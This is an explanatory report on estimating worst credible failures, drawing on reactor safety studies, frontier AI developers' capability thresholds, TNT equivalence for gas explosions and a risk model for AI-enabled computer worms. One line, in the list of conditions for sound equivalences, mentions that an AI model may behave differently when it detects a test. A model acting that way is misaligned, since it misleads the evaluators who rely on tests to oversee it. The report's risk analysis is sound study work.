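# Worst-Case Credible Failures in Frontier AI Risk Evaluation: Causal Models, Past Incidents and Proxies

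## What a worst credible failure is, and how reactor safety estimates one

Risk assessment establishes what could go wrong with a technology, how likely that is, and how much harm would follow. Where accidents are common, as on the roads, counting them gives most of the answer, but frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models) has had few accidents. Developers and governments want to know how much harm a model could do if, for example, it helped someone make a biological weapon or attacked a power grid, and they have to decide how much protection to demand before anything like that has happened. Nuclear engineers faced much the same problem around 1950. They took about twenty-five years to develop a method, which critics attacked harshly when it appeared, and parts of it are now used in proposals for AI.

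To make a mechanistic estimate of a failure that has not happened, an analyst writes down the steps that would lead to the harm and estimates each one. The alternative is to use a proxy, something measurable that stands in for a risk nobody can measure. A proxy can be a test score, a past incident, or an equivalence, which converts one thing into an amount of a better-known thing, as when engineers express an explosion in kilograms of TNT. Either kind of estimate needs validation, a check against evidence that the analyst did not use to make it. Such evidence is scarce for rare disasters, almost by definition.

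A risk model is a written chain of causes from a source of danger to a harm, with or without probabilities. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, split the work into scenario building, which lays out the causal steps, and risk estimation, which assigns them a likelihood and a severity. They call for both, because estimates made without scenarios leave out whole routes to harm, and decision-makers need the estimates to weigh one risk against another.

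### Worst imaginable, worst credible, most likely

In MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a former ExxonMobil reliability engineer describes how his old profession chooses which failures to worry about. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit concerned with the dangers of superhuman AI; the views in the piece are the author's own.) Engineers look for "the credible scenario that has the highest consequence". In oil and gas, an exploding reactor vessel qualifies, but a meteor strike on the plant, the worst imaginable failure, does not. He also lists some ordinary refinery risks, with invented yearly probabilities: a valve scalds a worker (1 in 10), an ageing tower collapses and kills bystanders (1 in 100), a heat exchanger explodes and maims someone (1 in 1,000), and a gas leak poisons an operator (1 in 10,000). The scald is the most likely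 failure on this list, but the collapsing tower is the worst credible one.

A worst-case credible failure is the most harmful failure for which someone can state a plausible causal path. A meteor hitting the plant has a clear causal path, but engineers leave it out because they think it too improbable. Calling a failure "credible" therefore involves a judgement about probability, which nobody has written down. People who disagree about that judgement will disagree about the worst case. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, reserves special safety measures for risks that have, among other features, "a credible pathway to extreme harm". The reliability engineer takes human extinction as his highest-consequence credible scenario for advanced AI, but someone who finds the arguments for it unconvincing would exclude it as too improbable.

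### The maximum credible accident

Reactor safety began with this kind of unwritten judgement. According to *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016), a short history published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, early designers postulated a set of "maximum credible accidents" (later "design-basis accidents") and had to show that the plant could withstand each one. The list included loss of outside electrical power, a major rupture of the reactor's coolant pipes, the ejection of a control rod and the stoppage of a main pump. A meteor strike was not on this list either. Engineers called the approach deterministic. They attached no probabilities to the listed events and relied on judgement to make a catastrophe "incredible".

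The regulator of the time, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), also had a proxy. In 1947 it set up a Reactor Safeguards Committee, which the physicist Edward Teller led, and the committee proposed a rule for how far people should live from a reactor:

exclusion distance in miles = 0.01 × √(plant power in kilowatts)

For a reactor of 250,000 kilowatts at Hanford, the government's plutonium works in Washington State, the square root is 500 and the distance is 5 miles. The rule used power as a proxy for danger, which makes some sense because a more powerful reactor holds more radioactive material. But it didn't account for how the material would get out. The rule erred on the side of caution, and the committee defended it by pointing to how little was known. It failed in practice because the circles around Hanford's reactors extended beyond the reservation.

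The committee then looked for something better. According to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021), it noted in 1950 that showing the probability of a reactor disaster to be one in a million would settle its worries. General Electric, which ran Hanford, tried to do this. In 1953 its statistics director proposed treating a disaster as a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes, studying each link separately, and combining the results. Eight months later the company found that it could not get realistic figures. According to Bartel, the staff had trouble imagining all the paths to failure, the failure data did not fit the statistics, and the statisticians and engineers did not know each other's fields. Wellock, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian, adds that there was too little operating experience and computing power.

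### Deaths without probabilities: WASH-740

The first large public estimate therefore covered only one half of the risk, the consequences of an accident. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory prepared *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, usually cited as WASH-740, for the Atomic Energy Commission. Congress wanted it for a bill on compensation after nuclear accidents. The laboratory calculated that the worst accidents it considered possible at a typical reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat would cause 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and 7 billion dollars of property damage.

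Those figures assume that the reactor suddenly loses its coolant and that both the emergency cooling and the containment building fail. They also assume the worst weather and half of the reactor core in the air as fine particles, with no explanation of how it would get there. The calculation was therefore mechanistic only from the moment of release onwards, which pushed the figures up. In later decades the Nuclear Regulatory Commission concluded that the early studies of reactor accidents had been far too pessimistic about consequences.

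The AEC polled experts to estimate the probability. This was a crude early instance of expert judgement, which in the later cases means probabilities or quantities obtained from specialists by a structured procedure. Wellock reports that the experts' answer was around one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year), and that the AEC admitted no one knew the figure or ever would. Opponents of nuclear power quoted the estimated deaths and ignored the probability.

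An update in 1964–65 was meant to help but made things worse. Reactors had grown and held more radioactive material, so the new worst case came to as many as 45,000 deaths, 100,000 injuries and $17 billion in damage. To put this in proportion, the AEC obtained two estimates of how likely a major accident was. The Planning Research Corporation used the small amount of operating data available and concluded that one was no more likely than once in 500 reactor-years. A short record without disasters can rule out only high accident rates, and this upper bound still allowed two major accidents a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. The other estimate combined judgement, failure data and system diagrams, and ranged from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10,000 trillion per reactor-year. Wellock remarks that even the highest of these probabilities means one accident for a reactor that had been running since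 the time of the dinosaurs. The two estimates differ by a factor of at least 200,000. AEC staff judged them useless, and the commission did not publish the update.

A discovery about the containment building, the last barrier, forced the AEC back to probabilities. Until 1966 regulators had counted on this building to hold whatever escaped from the reactor. That year their advisers recognised that in the new, larger plants a melting core might have enough energy to go through the reactor vessel and breach the containment. Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, later said that nobody could go on claiming that a severe accident would do no harm outside the plant, so the case for reactors had to be that such an accident was very improbable. Making that case required someone to estimate the probability.

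### Fault trees and event trees

In 1962 Bell Labs devised the fault tree for the American ballistic missile programme. An analyst puts the unwanted event at the top and works backwards through its possible causes, joining them with "and" where all of them must occur and with "or" where any one is enough. For example, a cooling pump might stop only if the mains supply and the backup both fail, and the backup might fail if either the diesel generator does not start or someone has left it switched off. If the probability is 1 in 100 for the mains failing, 2 in 100 for the generator not starting and 1 in 100 for it being left off, the probability that the backup fails is about 3 in 100, because small probabilities joined by "or" can simply be added. Multiplying this by the 1 in 100 probability of a mains failure gives a probability of about 3 in 10,000 that the pump stops.

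An event tree runs in the opposite direction, from an initiating event, such as a broken pipe, to its possible outcomes. It branches at each barrier according to whether the barrier holds or fails. The fault trees supply the probabilities at the branches.

Take an initiating event with a probability of 1 in 1,000 a year and two barriers that each fail 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, the path on which everything goes wrong has a probability of

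1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in 10 million a year.

Now suppose that whatever defeats the first barrier tends to damage the second, so that the second fails 1 time in 10 once the first has failed. The product becomes

1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1 in a million a year.

Over a million years of operation the whole tree looks like this:

| Path after the initiating event | Occurrences, independent barriers | Occurrences, dependent barriers |
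|---|---|---|
| First barrier holds | 990 | 990 |
| First fails, second holds | 9.9 | 9 |
| Both fail | 0.1 | 1 |

The disaster has become ten times as frequent, while the frequency of the near miss in the middle row has hardly changed. An operator who carefully counted near misses would almost certainly miss the difference. Analysts have to identify the dependence between barriers by understanding how the barriers work, and if they overlook it, their estimate of the disaster's frequency will be too low.

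This happened in a dispute about emergency shutdown. In 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the AEC's safety advisers, considered what would follow if the shutdown system failed during a routine disturbance, such as a loss of feedwater. Each plant had about one such disturbance a year, and he thought that shutdown failed about once in 1,000 attempts, so 1,000 reactors would have about one such event a year. General Electric put the odds at less than one in 400 trillion. Multiplication easily produces numbers like that. Five devices that each fail one time in 1,000 give one in 1,000 trillion if their failures are treated as independent. Epler had allowed for common causes, such as an electrical fire or a manufacturing defect that disables all the redundant parts together, and such a defect had already knocked out the shutdown relays of a West German reactor. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser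 at the AEC, spoke of "fake probabilities". Experts in three countries put the figure between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000.

The same quarrel led AEC staff to write down an informal goal of keeping the chance of a major accident to one in a million, and the chance of any single scenario to one in 10 million. Wellock points out that it would take generations of operating experience to confirm that a plant met such goals.

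### WASH-1400 and what happened next

In 1972 the AEC hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to attempt the full calculation. Hanauer wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Nearly 60 people worked on the study, which cost several million dollars. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had succeeded the AEC as regulator, published it in October 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, or WASH-1400, with an appendix on failures that share a cause. Rasmussen's team used event trees to set out the accident sequences and fault trees to calculate their probabilities. They estimated about one complete core meltdown in 20,000 reactor-years.

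Most of the trouble came from how the study presented its results. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission told readers that non-nuclear events were about 10,000 times more likely than nuclear plants to kill large numbers of people. A footnote explained that the nuclear figures counted only deaths soon after the accident, for consistency with the other hazards. The comparison therefore left out cancers that appear years later, a large omission for radiation. A panel of the American Physical Society objected to this omission and to the way the team had predicted the performance of emergency cooling. According to Wellock, the faults that critics found included incomplete data, flawed calculations and too little peer review. In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that the study had "greatly understated" the uncertainty of its accident probabilities. In January 1979 the commission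 disowned the executive summary, a step that *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a retrospective on the agency's own blog, describes as a public humiliation.

Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its coolant and part of its core melted. Rasmussen's team had found that coolant was more likely to escape through a small break than a large one, and that the calculation had to include operator mistakes. Both mattered at Three Mile Island. The older method had focused on the rupture of a big pipe, and General Electric had complained in the 1960s that the AEC's list of design-basis events overlooked small mishaps that could grow into serious accidents. The accident restored the study's reputation, and the commission later built its regulation around the study's method.

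Three Mile Island was good evidence for the paths in the risk model but, if anything, counted slightly against the headline probability of one meltdown in 20,000 reactor-years. At that rate, if 100 reactors, the number the study used for its comparisons, had run from October 1975 to March 1979, the chance of a meltdown in that time would have been under 2 per cent. A single event proves little, though, and this one was a partial melt. An absence of meltdowns would also do little to confirm the estimate, since 100 reactors would average only one meltdown in 200 years.

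Later analysts disagreed about the probabilities in WASH-1400. A 1982 report by Science Applications Inc. found them too low, and the industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations replied that the report's own estimates were too high by a factor of 30. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's next big study, in 1990, produced a core melt probability close to the one in WASH-1400, with overlapping uncertainty ranges, as Rasmussen himself pointed out. But agreement between two risk models of the same kind supports the estimate less than agreement with actual events would.

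The Fukushima accident of 2011 exposed a different weakness. Rasmussen's team had considered tsunamis, but reasoned that a coastal plant must be designed for the largest waves expected and judged the remaining risk negligible. At Fukushima, the tsunami came over the seawall. The accident does not strictly refute the study, which covered American plants, but the team had correctly identified this path to failure and then set it aside because they assumed a barrier would be high enough.

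### How AI developers do it now

AI developers' approach resembles reactor safety before 1975. Twelve companies have published policies for severe risks. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). In outline, a developer first describes a few ways its models might contribute to a catastrophe. This description is a threat model, meaning a risk model that includes a hostile person. The developer uses it to set a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which it promises extra safeguards. It then tests each new model. If the results cross the threshold, the developer must protect the model's parameters better against theft, restrict what users can get out of the model, or both. Nine of the twelve policies have such thresholds, and eight include conditions for halting development if the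 safeguards are not ready.

In these tests, uplift is how much more a person can achieve with an AI system than with other available tools. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Capability elicitation is the effort to make a model show the most it can do in a test, since too little effort would lead testers to underestimate it. Seven policies address elicitation.

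The threshold is therefore based on a causal account of how harm could occur. Google DeepMind is the most explicit about this. It identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and sets the threshold at the minimum abilities a model would need to follow one. Developers then use a test result as a proxy to decide whether to apply safeguards, without returning to the causal account. Reactor designers in 1960 also chose a few credible events by judgement, without probabilities, and built protections against them. But they could calculate whether a given pump would keep a given core cool after a pipe broke, and no comparable calculation leads from a test score to a number of casualties. Touzet and colleagues object that developers treat capability scores as the output of a risk model, when they are inputs to one. A score doesn't show who would attack, what they would attack or which further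 steps they would have to manage. The reliability engineer at MIRI writes that "Frontier AI labs have benchmarks", whereas safety engineers have years of failure data and detailed causal models of their plants.

Outside graders have tried to measure how much of the causal story the companies provide. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve policies on 65 criteria that they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Their employer is SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management. The overall scores run from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. For risk modelling alone, seven of the twelve came out as follows:

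| Provider | Risk modelling overall | Published risk models | Method | Outside validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 41% | 50% | 39% | 25% |
| xAI | 31% | 50% | 2% | 50% |
| Anthropic | 29% | 25% | 21% | 50% |
| OpenAI | 18% | 25% | 9% | 25% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 25% | 9% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 13% | 25% | 9% | 0% |
| Cohere | 9% | 10% | 11% | 0% |

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and NVIDIA each score 9% for method. Cohere also scores 9%, but for risk modelling as a whole. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a token 10% for stating how they build their risk models, which carries most of the weight, and another 10% for ranking risks by severity and probability. NVIDIA got nothing for the first and 50% for the second, because it has a formula for scoring risks, though the formula apparently has no connection to scenarios. Meta scores highest because it writes out threat scenarios for each catastrophic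 outcome and commits to mapping the causal pathways. xAI lists five concrete steps towards a biological or chemical weapon but explains almost nothing about how it chose them.

Stelling and colleagues graded published documents, and a company may do more in private than it publishes, or less than it promises. Companies score points for having a commitment, whatever its quality. The scores also cover only one point in time, and Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, after the grading. But none of the twelve companies publishes a severity or a probability for any of its risk models, and that finding does not depend on fine judgements about percentages. The industry has lists of credible accidents but no equivalent of the WASH-1400 reactor safety study.

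Other assessors have made similar complaints. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), a report card from a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, wrote that the reasoning that should link a given test to the risk is "usually absent". Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find that safety practice for frontier AI often departs from established risk management. They also note that the science lacks a stable consensus, which makes it harder to blame the companies for every gap.

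Laws have begun to rely on these policies. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish one and allows fines of up to a million dollars per violation. In Europe the reference document is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that signs can use the Code to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. For models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, the Code calls for risk modelling and requires measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found in December 2025 that companies fell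 below that standard in areas including transparent threat modelling and measurable thresholds. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Meta with more detail on its threat modelling but still recommends that Google DeepMind make its thresholds measurable.

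## Explosions: the TNT equivalent and physical simulation

Unlike reactor designers, explosion engineers can set off the event they are studying and measure it. They have compared both a proxy, the TNT equivalent, and a mechanistic estimate, a computer simulation of the burning gas, with large-scale tests. The proxy came into use for gas clouds after a chemical factory near Flixborough in England blew up in 1974. According to *A Critical Review of the Equivalent Stoichiometric Cloud Model Q9* (Tam, Tan and Savvides, 2021), it was used both in the inquiry into that accident and to assess other plants.

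### The conversion

Engineers have measured the blast from TNT at many distances. If they know how much TNT a gas leak is worth, they can look up the pressure at a nearby building. The conversion goes through energy:

equivalent TNT mass = efficiency factor × fuel mass × heat of combustion of the fuel ÷ energy of TNT

The heat of combustion is the energy that a kilogram of fuel releases when it burns. The efficiency factor is the share of that energy that goes into the blast wave. The factor is well below 1 in most accidents, because much of the gas burns slowly or takes no part in the explosion.

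A second formula links mass to distance. Engineers divide the distance R, in metres, by the cube root of the TNT mass W, in kilograms, and call the result the scaled distance:

Z = R / W^(1/3)

Two TNT charges produce the same peak overpressure (the rise above normal air pressure) wherever Z, the distance divided by the cube root of the charge's mass, is the same. The cube root appears because the energy spreads through a volume, which grows with the cube of distance. A charge eight times as heavy therefore produces a given overpressure at twice the distance.

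Suppose 1,000 kg of methane leaks and explodes. Methane releases about 50 megajoules per kilogram and TNT about 4.6, so the leak holds as much energy as roughly 10,900 kg of TNT. With an efficiency factor of 0.03, the TNT equivalent is about 330 kg, and with a factor of 0.51 it is about 5,500 kg. The second mass is 17 times the first, so any given overpressure reaches about 2.6 times as far (the cube root of 17). An overpressure of 90 kilopascals, a little under normal air pressure, would reach about 23 m in the first case and 60 m in the second, which makes the affected area more than six times as large.

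Because the distance scales with the cube root of the factor, a large error in the factor causes a much smaller error in the distance. Changing the factor from 0.01 to 1 increases the distance less than fivefold.

### Hydrogen and rocket fuel

Chen, Wu and Li (2023), in *Assessment of modeling methods for predicting load resulting from hydrogen-air detonation*, trace the usual range for the factor, 0.01 to 0.1, to an analysis of more than 120 points of damage from 23 accidents. About 97 per cent of the cases fell within that range, and the average was 0.04. The TNT equivalent therefore relies on a second proxy, the record of past accidents.

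Chen and his co-authors tried the average factor on an outdoor test in which an earlier team had filled a 300 m³ tent with hydrogen and air and detonated the mixture with 10 grams of explosive. The formula gave about 8 kg of TNT and an overpressure of 21 kilopascals at 15.6 m, where a sensor had recorded 91 kilopascals. To match that reading, they had to raise the factor to 0.51, or about 100 kg of TNT. For smaller tests, one in front of a concrete wall and two in an open-fronted steel chamber, they needed a factor of 1.

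Their explanation is that gas in an accident usually mixes unevenly with air and burns without detonating, whereas the tests used an even mixture and a detonator. If that is right, the usual range fairly describes a typical accident. But it underestimates the explosion in a worst-case credible failure.

Once they had fitted the factor at 15.6 m, they could check the method at the other sensors. The figures below are peak overpressures in multiples of normal air pressure, with distances worked out from the scaled ones:

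| Distance from ignition | Measured | TNT equivalent | Simulation with chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 m (inside the cloud) | 18.3 | 23.3 | 15.1 |
| 6.2 m | 4.9 | 9.4 | 6.9 |
| 8.2 m | 3.7 | 4.4 | 3.3 |
| 11.7 m | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 15.6 m | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

The TNT column agrees with the last measurement because it was fitted to match it, so only the rows above are evidence about the method. They show good agreement except close to the cloud, where the TNT figure is nearly double the measured one. At a very close sensor in the steel chamber, the TNT figure was almost six times too high.

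A blast's effect also depends on how long the pressure lasts. TNT detonates more than three times as fast as the hydrogen mixture, and its pressure pulse is shorter. At 15.6 m, where the peak pressures matched, the TNT calculation gave an impulse (the pressure summed over the pulse) 38 per cent below the measured value. In the test with the concrete wall, the calculation underestimated the movement at the wall's centre by 35 per cent. An engineer who used it could therefore overestimate the peak pressure near the cloud and still build a wall that was too weak.

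Rocket builders have no established standard for the safe distance from methane and oxygen propellants. In *Results from Gaseous Methane/Oxygen Mixture Testing*, Reveles, Lambert and colleagues filled vinyl balloons 1.8 to 4.9 m across with a gaseous mixture of the two and ignited them on top of a tower in 46 tests. Most of the balloons detonated. The overpressure matched the TNT predictions far from the tower but was about 20 to 40 per cent lower than predicted close to it.

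Reveles and her co-authors write that, with a factor of 10 per cent, a kilogram of hydrocarbon is equivalent to 5 kg of TNT, but the formula gives about 1.1 kg. If they used the 5 kg figure for their predictions, the factor that produced the good match at a distance was actually nearly a half, close to the one for the hydrogen tent.

The tests also produced a scaling law that does not involve TNT. When Reveles and colleagues measured distance in balloon radii, the overpressures from all sizes fell on a single curve:

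overpressure ÷ normal air pressure = 12 × (distance ÷ balloon radius)^(−1.75)

They warn that a balloon of ready-mixed gas does not reproduce a credible accident, in which very cold liquids would spill and mix. They believe the balloon results are an upper bound on the pressure from such a spill, but had not yet tested this.

### Buncefield

A block of TNT is small and releases its energy almost at once, so engineers can treat it as a point. A gas cloud may be hundreds of metres wide, and its blast depends on how the flame crosses it. In still, open gas the flame burns slowly and produces little pressure. Walls trap the hot gas and let pressure build up (confinement). Pipes and other obstacles (congestion) stir the gas ahead of the flame, making it burn faster, which in turn pushes gas harder past the next obstacle. The flame also speeds up more readily in more reactive fuels. A flame that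 stays below the speed of sound is a deflagration. If it accelerates far enough, a shock wave can ignite the gas ahead, and the cloud detonates, with pressures above 10 bar at the front. The TNT formula has no term for confinement, congestion or reactivity, so the efficiency factor must account for all three.

*Comparison of Explosion Methods for Large-Scale Unconfined Elongated Explosions* (Ahumada, Krishnan and colleagues, 2019) compared the predictions of seven quick methods with the results of 12 tests in a pipe-filled rig that resembled a petrochemical plant. The TNT method overestimated the pressure at the source, before any detonation, by between 2,000 and 600,000 per cent. Seven of the tests, all with propane, went on to detonate. Two of the methods could not have predicted this, because their rules exclude detonation for fuels of propane's reactivity. The only method that predicted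 all seven detonations also wrongly predicted detonation in three of the other five tests.

In December 2005 a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield fuel depot in England. The vapour formed a cloud only 2 to 3 m deep that covered more than 100,000 square metres, and it exploded. In 2007 the Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *Explosion Mechanism Advisory Group report* concluded that no major hazard assessment of the depot would have anticipated such a severe explosion. Most of the cloud was in the open, and there was little pipework to speed up a flame. The board at first accepted the industry's view that the event was unprecedented, but then found seven somewhat similar earlier incidents, which apparently nobody had investigated thoroughly.

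The advisory group suspected the trees and undergrowth along a lane beside the depot, but could not find one scenario that fitted all the damage. A later industry project concluded that a spark in a pump house had probably started a deflagration, which became a detonation in the dense vegetation. *Dispersion & Explosion Characteristics of Large Vapour Clouds* (Burgan, 2014) summarises the experiments that followed. In eight of them, a team ignited propane and air inside rows of cut trees up to 100 m long. Two of the eight detonated, both in rows 4.5 m wide. A row only 2 m wide did not, although it had more than twice as many trees per square metre. The tests showed that trees can turn a fire into a detonation, but the team could not work out under what conditions. Some specialists still doubt that a detonation explains Buncefield and have proposed that the flame advanced in bursts.

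Burgan accepts the TNT equivalent only for clouds less than 50 m in radius. For larger clouds, the project derived a separate formula from its tests and simulations. Petrol overflowing in still air, as at Buncefield, forms a cloud 100 m in radius after about five minutes and 200 m after about twenty.

In *Review of Vapor Cloud Explosion Incidents*, Atkinson, Hall and McGillivray (2016) examined 24 major explosions for the American and British safety authorities. Twelve clearly happened with little or no wind and another five probably did, although such weather occurs only about 5 per cent of the time. They think this is probably because even a modest leak can build up into a large cloud when there is no wind. In many of these cases the overpressure exceeded 2 bar across almost the whole cloud, including the open parts. An assessor who assumed ordinary weather and looked for danger only among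 the pipes would have missed the conditions behind most of these accidents.

### What a simulation computes

A physical simulation calculates the blast without an efficiency factor. The program divides the space into small cells and, at each short time step, calculates how much gas flows between neighbouring cells, how turbulent the gas is, how much fuel burns and how far the heat raises the pressure. These calculations give the pressure on a wall.

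For the hydrogen tent, the simulation in the table modelled 22 chemical reactions across about 24 million cells. It took 184 hours of computing, compared with about 10 for the TNT version. At the very close sensor in the steel chamber, the simulation was 22 per cent too low, while the TNT figure was almost six times too high. Chen and colleagues began each run with a pocket of hot, compressed gas that made the cloud detonate, so they calculated the effects of a detonation but not whether one would happen, which was the difficult question at Buncefield.

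Simulating in such detail takes too much computation for an oil platform, where engineers may need to simulate hundreds of leaks. They have to use much larger cells, even though an obstacle as thin as 1 mm can speed up a flame. *45 Years of Modelling Gas Explosions with the PDR Concept* (Hisken, Zambare and colleagues) describes the usual solution, which the Norwegian program FLACS adopted in the 1980s. The program records what fraction of each cell is blocked, then adds drag and turbulence for pipes too small to represent individually. Developers adjust the constants in the drag and turbulence terms until the results fit experiments. The mechanistic estimate therefore has fitted factors too, although each applies to a particular physical process.

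After an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, the offshore industry paid for tests at realistic size to validate explosion models. Tam and his co-authors report that every model, including the most advanced simulations of the day, grossly underpredicted the pressures, some by a factor of 100 or 1,000. Developers used the new measurements to improve their programs, and FLACS became the industry's standard.

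Users of physical simulation then reintroduced an equivalence. A real leak produces an irregular cloud in which the concentration of gas varies. To save time, users commonly replace it with a box of evenly mixed gas, whose size they calculate by a rule called Q9. Tam and colleagues find no theoretical basis for this replacement, and call it "purely an assumption created for expediency". They checked it against twenty tests in which jets of natural gas filled a 28 m mock-up of a platform module. Q9's predictions averaged about 0.6 of the measured maximum pressure, although the industry commonly regarded the rule as cautious.

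Simulating the irregular cloud directly did not solve the problem, because the predicted pressure depended on the size of the grid cells. Predictions averaged 0.68 of the measured pressure with 0.5 m cells and 0.30 with 1.33 m cells. For one wall on an existing facility, Q9 gave a design pressure of 0.4 bar, while another rule for sizing the box gave 1.3 bar. Two of the three authors came from BP, which has used the other rule, but the comparison with the twenty tests does not depend on which rule BP prefers.

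A simulation's accuracy also depends on who runs it. In some benchmark studies, modellers have to predict an explosion before they see the measurements. Hisken and colleagues report that users without experience of validating similar cases can introduce large errors. They also note that developers usually validate the final pressure, in which errors from separate parts of the program can cancel out. Such errors may go unnoticed until someone applies the program to a new kind of problem, such as an explosion in a vented building.

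A simulation is therefore not automatically more accurate than a conversion, but its errors are easier to investigate. Engineers can look for the step that went wrong and design an experiment on it, as they did with the trees, whereas a wrong efficiency factor gives them much less information about the cause.

### Four conditions for a sound equivalence

Experience with TNT suggests four conditions that an equivalence should meet. The list is this report's own analysis and does not appear in this form in the explosion literature.

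1. Both things act through the same quantity. Far from a gas cloud, people and buildings feel much the same pressure wave as they would from TNT, and the conversion works. Close to the cloud the waves differ. A wall that responds to the length of the push may need a different TNT mass from a window that breaks at a certain peak pressure.

2. There is a known scaling law. The cube-root law allows engineers to go from a small charge to a large one, and it tells them how much an error in the mass matters. Without such a law, a result at one size says little about another size.

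3. Tests cover the range of use. The factors from 23 accidents did not cover an evenly mixed cloud that detonates, and before Buncefield nobody had shown what a long row of trees does to a flame. Failures of this kind are the most dangerous, because the formula still produces a number outside its range, with no sign that anything is wrong.

4. The thing measured does not react to being measured. Hydrogen burns in the same way whether or not there are sensors around it. A human attacker can study the defenders' measurements and choose another route, and an AI model may behave differently if it detects a test. Blast engineers never have to check this condition, so their methods offer no help where it fails.

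## Computer worms: estimating from WannaCry and NotPetya

Nobody can release a destructive computer worm just to measure the damage, so analysts have to work from the few that have already done serious harm. Halstead and Righetti (2026) did this in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research organisation. They estimated that worms would do billions of dollars more economic damage a year if AI models could take over the hardest part of making one. Much of that estimate is based on two attacks in 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya.

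A worm is a malicious program that copies itself from one computer to another, so the attacker doesn't have to break into each one. Halstead and Righetti considered only worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data on many machines.

### The two worms

WannaCry began to spread on 12 May 2017. It encrypted files and demanded a ransom, apparently to raise money for North Korea, and infected about 230,000 computers in seven hours. Then a security researcher found a kill switch in the code and triggered it. The attackers had collected only about $250,000.

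NotPetya followed on 27 June. Russian state hackers aimed it at Ukraine, where it wiped a tenth of all computers, according to a Ukrainian official. It also displayed a ransom demand, but victims who paid could not recover their files. It reached other countries through companies with offices in Ukraine, such as the shipping firm Maersk, and also hit Russian companies.

Both worms used code that the US National Security Agency had developed for spying. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers stole this code and published it in April 2017. Halstead and Righetti call such code an "elite exploit", meaning that it uses a flaw in software on more than 10 million machines, gives the attacker extensive control, and spreads without any action by the user, such as opening an email. They think making an elite exploit is the bottleneck because it is much harder than all the other work on a worm. Their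 best evidence is that they know of no other major worm since 2009, yet these two appeared within two and a half months of the leak.

The same episode is also some evidence against the claim. Anyone could download the leaked code, and the world has a million hobbyist hackers by the survey's rough estimate. None of them produced a comparable worm before most users had installed the security update, so the rest of the work must have been hard too. Even the North Korean code was full of errors. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge this, and say they don't know whether North Korea and Russia lacked exploits of their own or were saving them for espionage. They also accept that a worm without an elite exploit might do as much harm.

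### Capability, willingness and damage

The risk model divides attackers into five classes. For each class, Halstead and Righetti estimate the probability that its members could launch a data-destroying worm within a year, and the probability that at least one of them would want to. The product of the two is p, the chance of an attack from that class. Then:

expected damage in a year = [1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)] × damage from one attack

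The term in square brackets is the probability that at least one class attacks. The risk model covers only the first attack, because a major worm might prompt better defences or attract imitators.

| Class of attacker | Able today (authors) | Willing: authors | Willing: experts | Willing: forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | about 0% | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| Professional working alone | about 0% | 85% | 85% | 99% |
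| Team of 10 | 0.1–5% | 4% | 60% | 90% |
| State team of 100 | 5–60% | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| State team of 1,000 | 90–100% | 3% | 35% | 5% |

Halstead and Righetti estimate that the people willing to release such a worm are unable to make one, while the states that could make one rarely want to release it. AI would change this by helping the people at the top of the table. Halstead and Righetti therefore imagine a test at the end of 2025 showing that a quarter of professionals, each working alone with the best AI models, can make an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. They also assume that the AI model has no safeguards and is open-weight, meaning anyone can run and alter it.

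Suppose this gave lone professionals a 5 per cent chance of completing a whole worm. Multiplying that by 85 per cent willingness gives a probability of about 4 per cent a year. To work out what the survey answers implied, Halstead and Righetti set the damage from one attack at $1 billion to $150 billion. At 4 per cent, that adds about $40 million to $6 billion a year in expected damage. Their own result, with all the classes included, is an increase of roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. The 90 per cent intervals around the individual estimates span a factor of ten to a hundred.

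The formula treats the classes as independent, although one leak equipped two of them in 2017 and one AI model could equip several. If attacks tend to cluster, the chance of at least one is lower than the formula gives, but the chance of several in the same year is higher than it would be if the classes were independent. The estimate leaves out every attack after the first.

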